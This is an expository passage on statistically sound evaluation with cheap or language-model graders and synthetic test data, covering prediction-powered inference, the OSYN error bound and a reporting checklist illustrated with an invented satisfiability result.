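Suppose the cheap grader marks 85% of 10,000 answers correct. On another 400 answers, it marks 84% correct and the experts mark 76% correct. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 85% gives an estimate of 77%. If the cheap grader and the experts disagree on 16% of the 400 answers, the margin of error is 3.9 points, compared with 4.2 points for the experts' grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts the weight given to the cheap grades, which reduces the margin to 3.6 points in this example.

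The estimate can be unbiased even if the cheap grader is badly biased. But both sets of answers must be random samples from the target, or the evaluator must weight them as described above. If a generator wrote all the questions, the method gives a good estimate of accuracy on that generator's questions but does not remove the inflation.

The number of labels this saves depends on the grader. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show that when two systems are compared using many cheap grades, the share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between cheap and trusted score differences. The same rule applies to a single score. In the example above, the correlation is 0.52, so the saving is about 27%.

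The reduction in labelling has varied across scientific applications. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled galaxies instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, but 5,569 people instead of 6,653 in a study of income and health insurance. In every application they tried, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the right answer.

Savings from language-model graders tend to be smaller. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* reports saving at most 12.2% of human labels with an off-the-shelf grader and 24.8% with one tuned for the task. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, argue that such a grader can at most double the effective amount of labelled data when it judges frontier models, and they found even smaller savings in practice. This limit is serious because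 evaluators most want to test the newest models, and no clearly better model is available to grade them.

The correction is still worth making when the saving is small. Gao and colleagues tested it on data from WMT, a yearly translation competition. The 95% confidence intervals based only on a language model's grades were very narrow, but they contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human grades alone.

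Their results also suggest using a permutation test when there are few human labels, because the standard significance test can then produce too many false positives. They also suggest comparing systems on the same inputs. With human grades alone, using different inputs for each system increased the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

### Estimating the true error from synthetic instances

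Prediction-powered inference needs real instances, even if most have no trusted label. *PERRY* (2025) notes that a different method is needed when the instances are synthetic too. Kulynych and colleagues warn that applying ordinary statistics to a mix of real and synthetic records gives unreliable confidence intervals. They add that methods with guarantees for fully synthetic records are only beginning to appear.

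Hoang Thanh and colleagues propose one way to use such data. Their method, OSYN, takes a trained model, a few hundred labelled target instances and a generator. It divides the space of possible instances into regions, usually one around each real instance, and generates hundreds of thousands of synthetic instances. In each region, it prefers those on which the model's error is high but close to its error on the real instance. It then calculates a lower bound on the model's true error E:

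$$E \ge \left(\sqrt{E_{\text{syn}}-\varepsilon-B+D}-\sqrt{D}\right)^2.$$

Here $E_{\text{syn}}$ is the error on the chosen synthetic instances, ε is the average difference in error between those instances and the real instances in the same regions, and B and D allow for chance.

The proof implies that $E_{\text{syn}}-\varepsilon$ is at most the model's error on the real instances when each region is weighted by its share of the synthetic instances. So the generator mostly supplies the weights, and the evidence about the model's mistakes still comes from real labels. The proof also assumes that the real instances are random draws from the target distribution and that synthetic instances fall into each region as often as target instances would. These frequencies are unknown in practice, so OSYN estimates them from the generator.

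In tests of eight classifiers on each of three datasets (credit, bank-marketing and income), OSYN's bound was below the true error in all 24 cases, by at most 4.5 percentage points. For a neural network on the bank data, the true error was 10.5%, the bound was 7.8%, and the error on unselected synthetic data was 18.5%.

These tests were easier than real use because the generator had trained on the same data that defined the true error, which an evaluator wouldn't have. A further experiment used generators trained on other data. With one trained on only a small set, the network's error on unselected synthetic data was 46.5%, while OSYN's bound was still 8.3%. This result is encouraging for OSYN and a strong reason not to trust a synthetic test by itself.

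The comparison with simpler methods is less convincing. The small labelled set was deliberately unrepresentative: 40% of its instances came from the rarer class, compared with 11.7% in the full bank data. This breaks the proof's assumption of random draws. It also put the main alternative at a disadvantage, because that method resampled the small set without correcting the class shares, and it estimated the network's error at 24.0%. The obvious first step would be to weight the classes back to their real shares, which would still leave the 500 labels with an effective sample size of about 375.

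OSYN also gives only an upper bound on accuracy, so it can show that a published score is too high but not that a model is at least 90% accurate.

### What to report

Readers can make most of these corrections themselves if the report gives them enough information.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The target, in words | Otherwise nobody can tell whether the score is inflated |
| The generator and all its settings | Others can reproduce the data and check it for faults found later |
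| Class shares in the test and in the target | Accuracy and precision depend on them |
| How many instances were discarded, and why | They are often the hardest ones |
| Scores by size and difficulty, with the number of items in each group | Readers can reweight them for their own target |
| Scores of simple baselines | They show how much of the score takes no real solving |
| The score on a second generator that the model hasn't trained on | It can reveal reliance on the first generator's quirks |
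| A margin of error that allows for related items | Treating copies as independent makes the margin far too narrow |

Publishing the model's answer to every item is better still, because readers can then form groups that the evaluator didn't think of. Old papers can also remain useful if they give their settings. The survey of random constraint problems from the 1990s could identify which experiments the flaw might affect because the papers had reported their settings.

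No survey seems to have counted how many papers report these things. The available evidence is indirect and concerns language models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that most evaluations with a language-model grader either treat its grades as true or correct them by rules of thumb, but it gives no count. Gao and colleagues say that human comparisons often have too few items to detect real differences. Neither statement shows how often papers on generated test data leave out the generator's settings or the discarded instances.

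Suppose a paper announces that its network "predicts satisfiability with 94.2% accuracy on 100,000 unseen formulas". The usual margin of error would be 0.1 points. Filling in the list for this invented result might give the following:

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Target | One company's formulas over the next 12 months |
| Generator | 1,000 seeds labelled by a solver, with 99 altered copies of each |
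| Class shares | Half satisfiable, in both the test and the target |
| Discarded | Seeds that the solver couldn't finish; similar formulas make up 5% of the target |
| Small formulas | 98% accuracy; 90% of the test and 60% of the rest of the target |
| Large formulas | 60% accuracy; 10% of the test and 40% of the rest of the target |
| Simple baseline | 76% on the test, using only the numbers of clauses and variables |
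| Second generator | 71%, with the target's mix of sizes |
| Related items | Worth about 1,980 independent formulas, if results on copies of a seed have a correlation of 0.5 |

Weighting the two formula sizes correctly lowers the estimate from 94.2% to 82.8%. The margin of error grows to 2.8 points, because the large formulas now have more weight and come from only about 100 seeds. Allowing for anything from 0% to 100% accuracy on the missing formulas then gives a range of 76% to 86%. A fairer headline would be "The network gets an estimated 76–86% of one company's formulas right, but only 71% of formulas from a second generator."

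The second generator's score is below the range even though the sizes match. The network may therefore be relying on a clue that weighting by size doesn't remove, perhaps the same one that lets the simple baseline reach 76%. Labelling 400 of the company's own formulas would show which figure is closer to the network's accuracy on such formulas, with a margin of error of at most five points.
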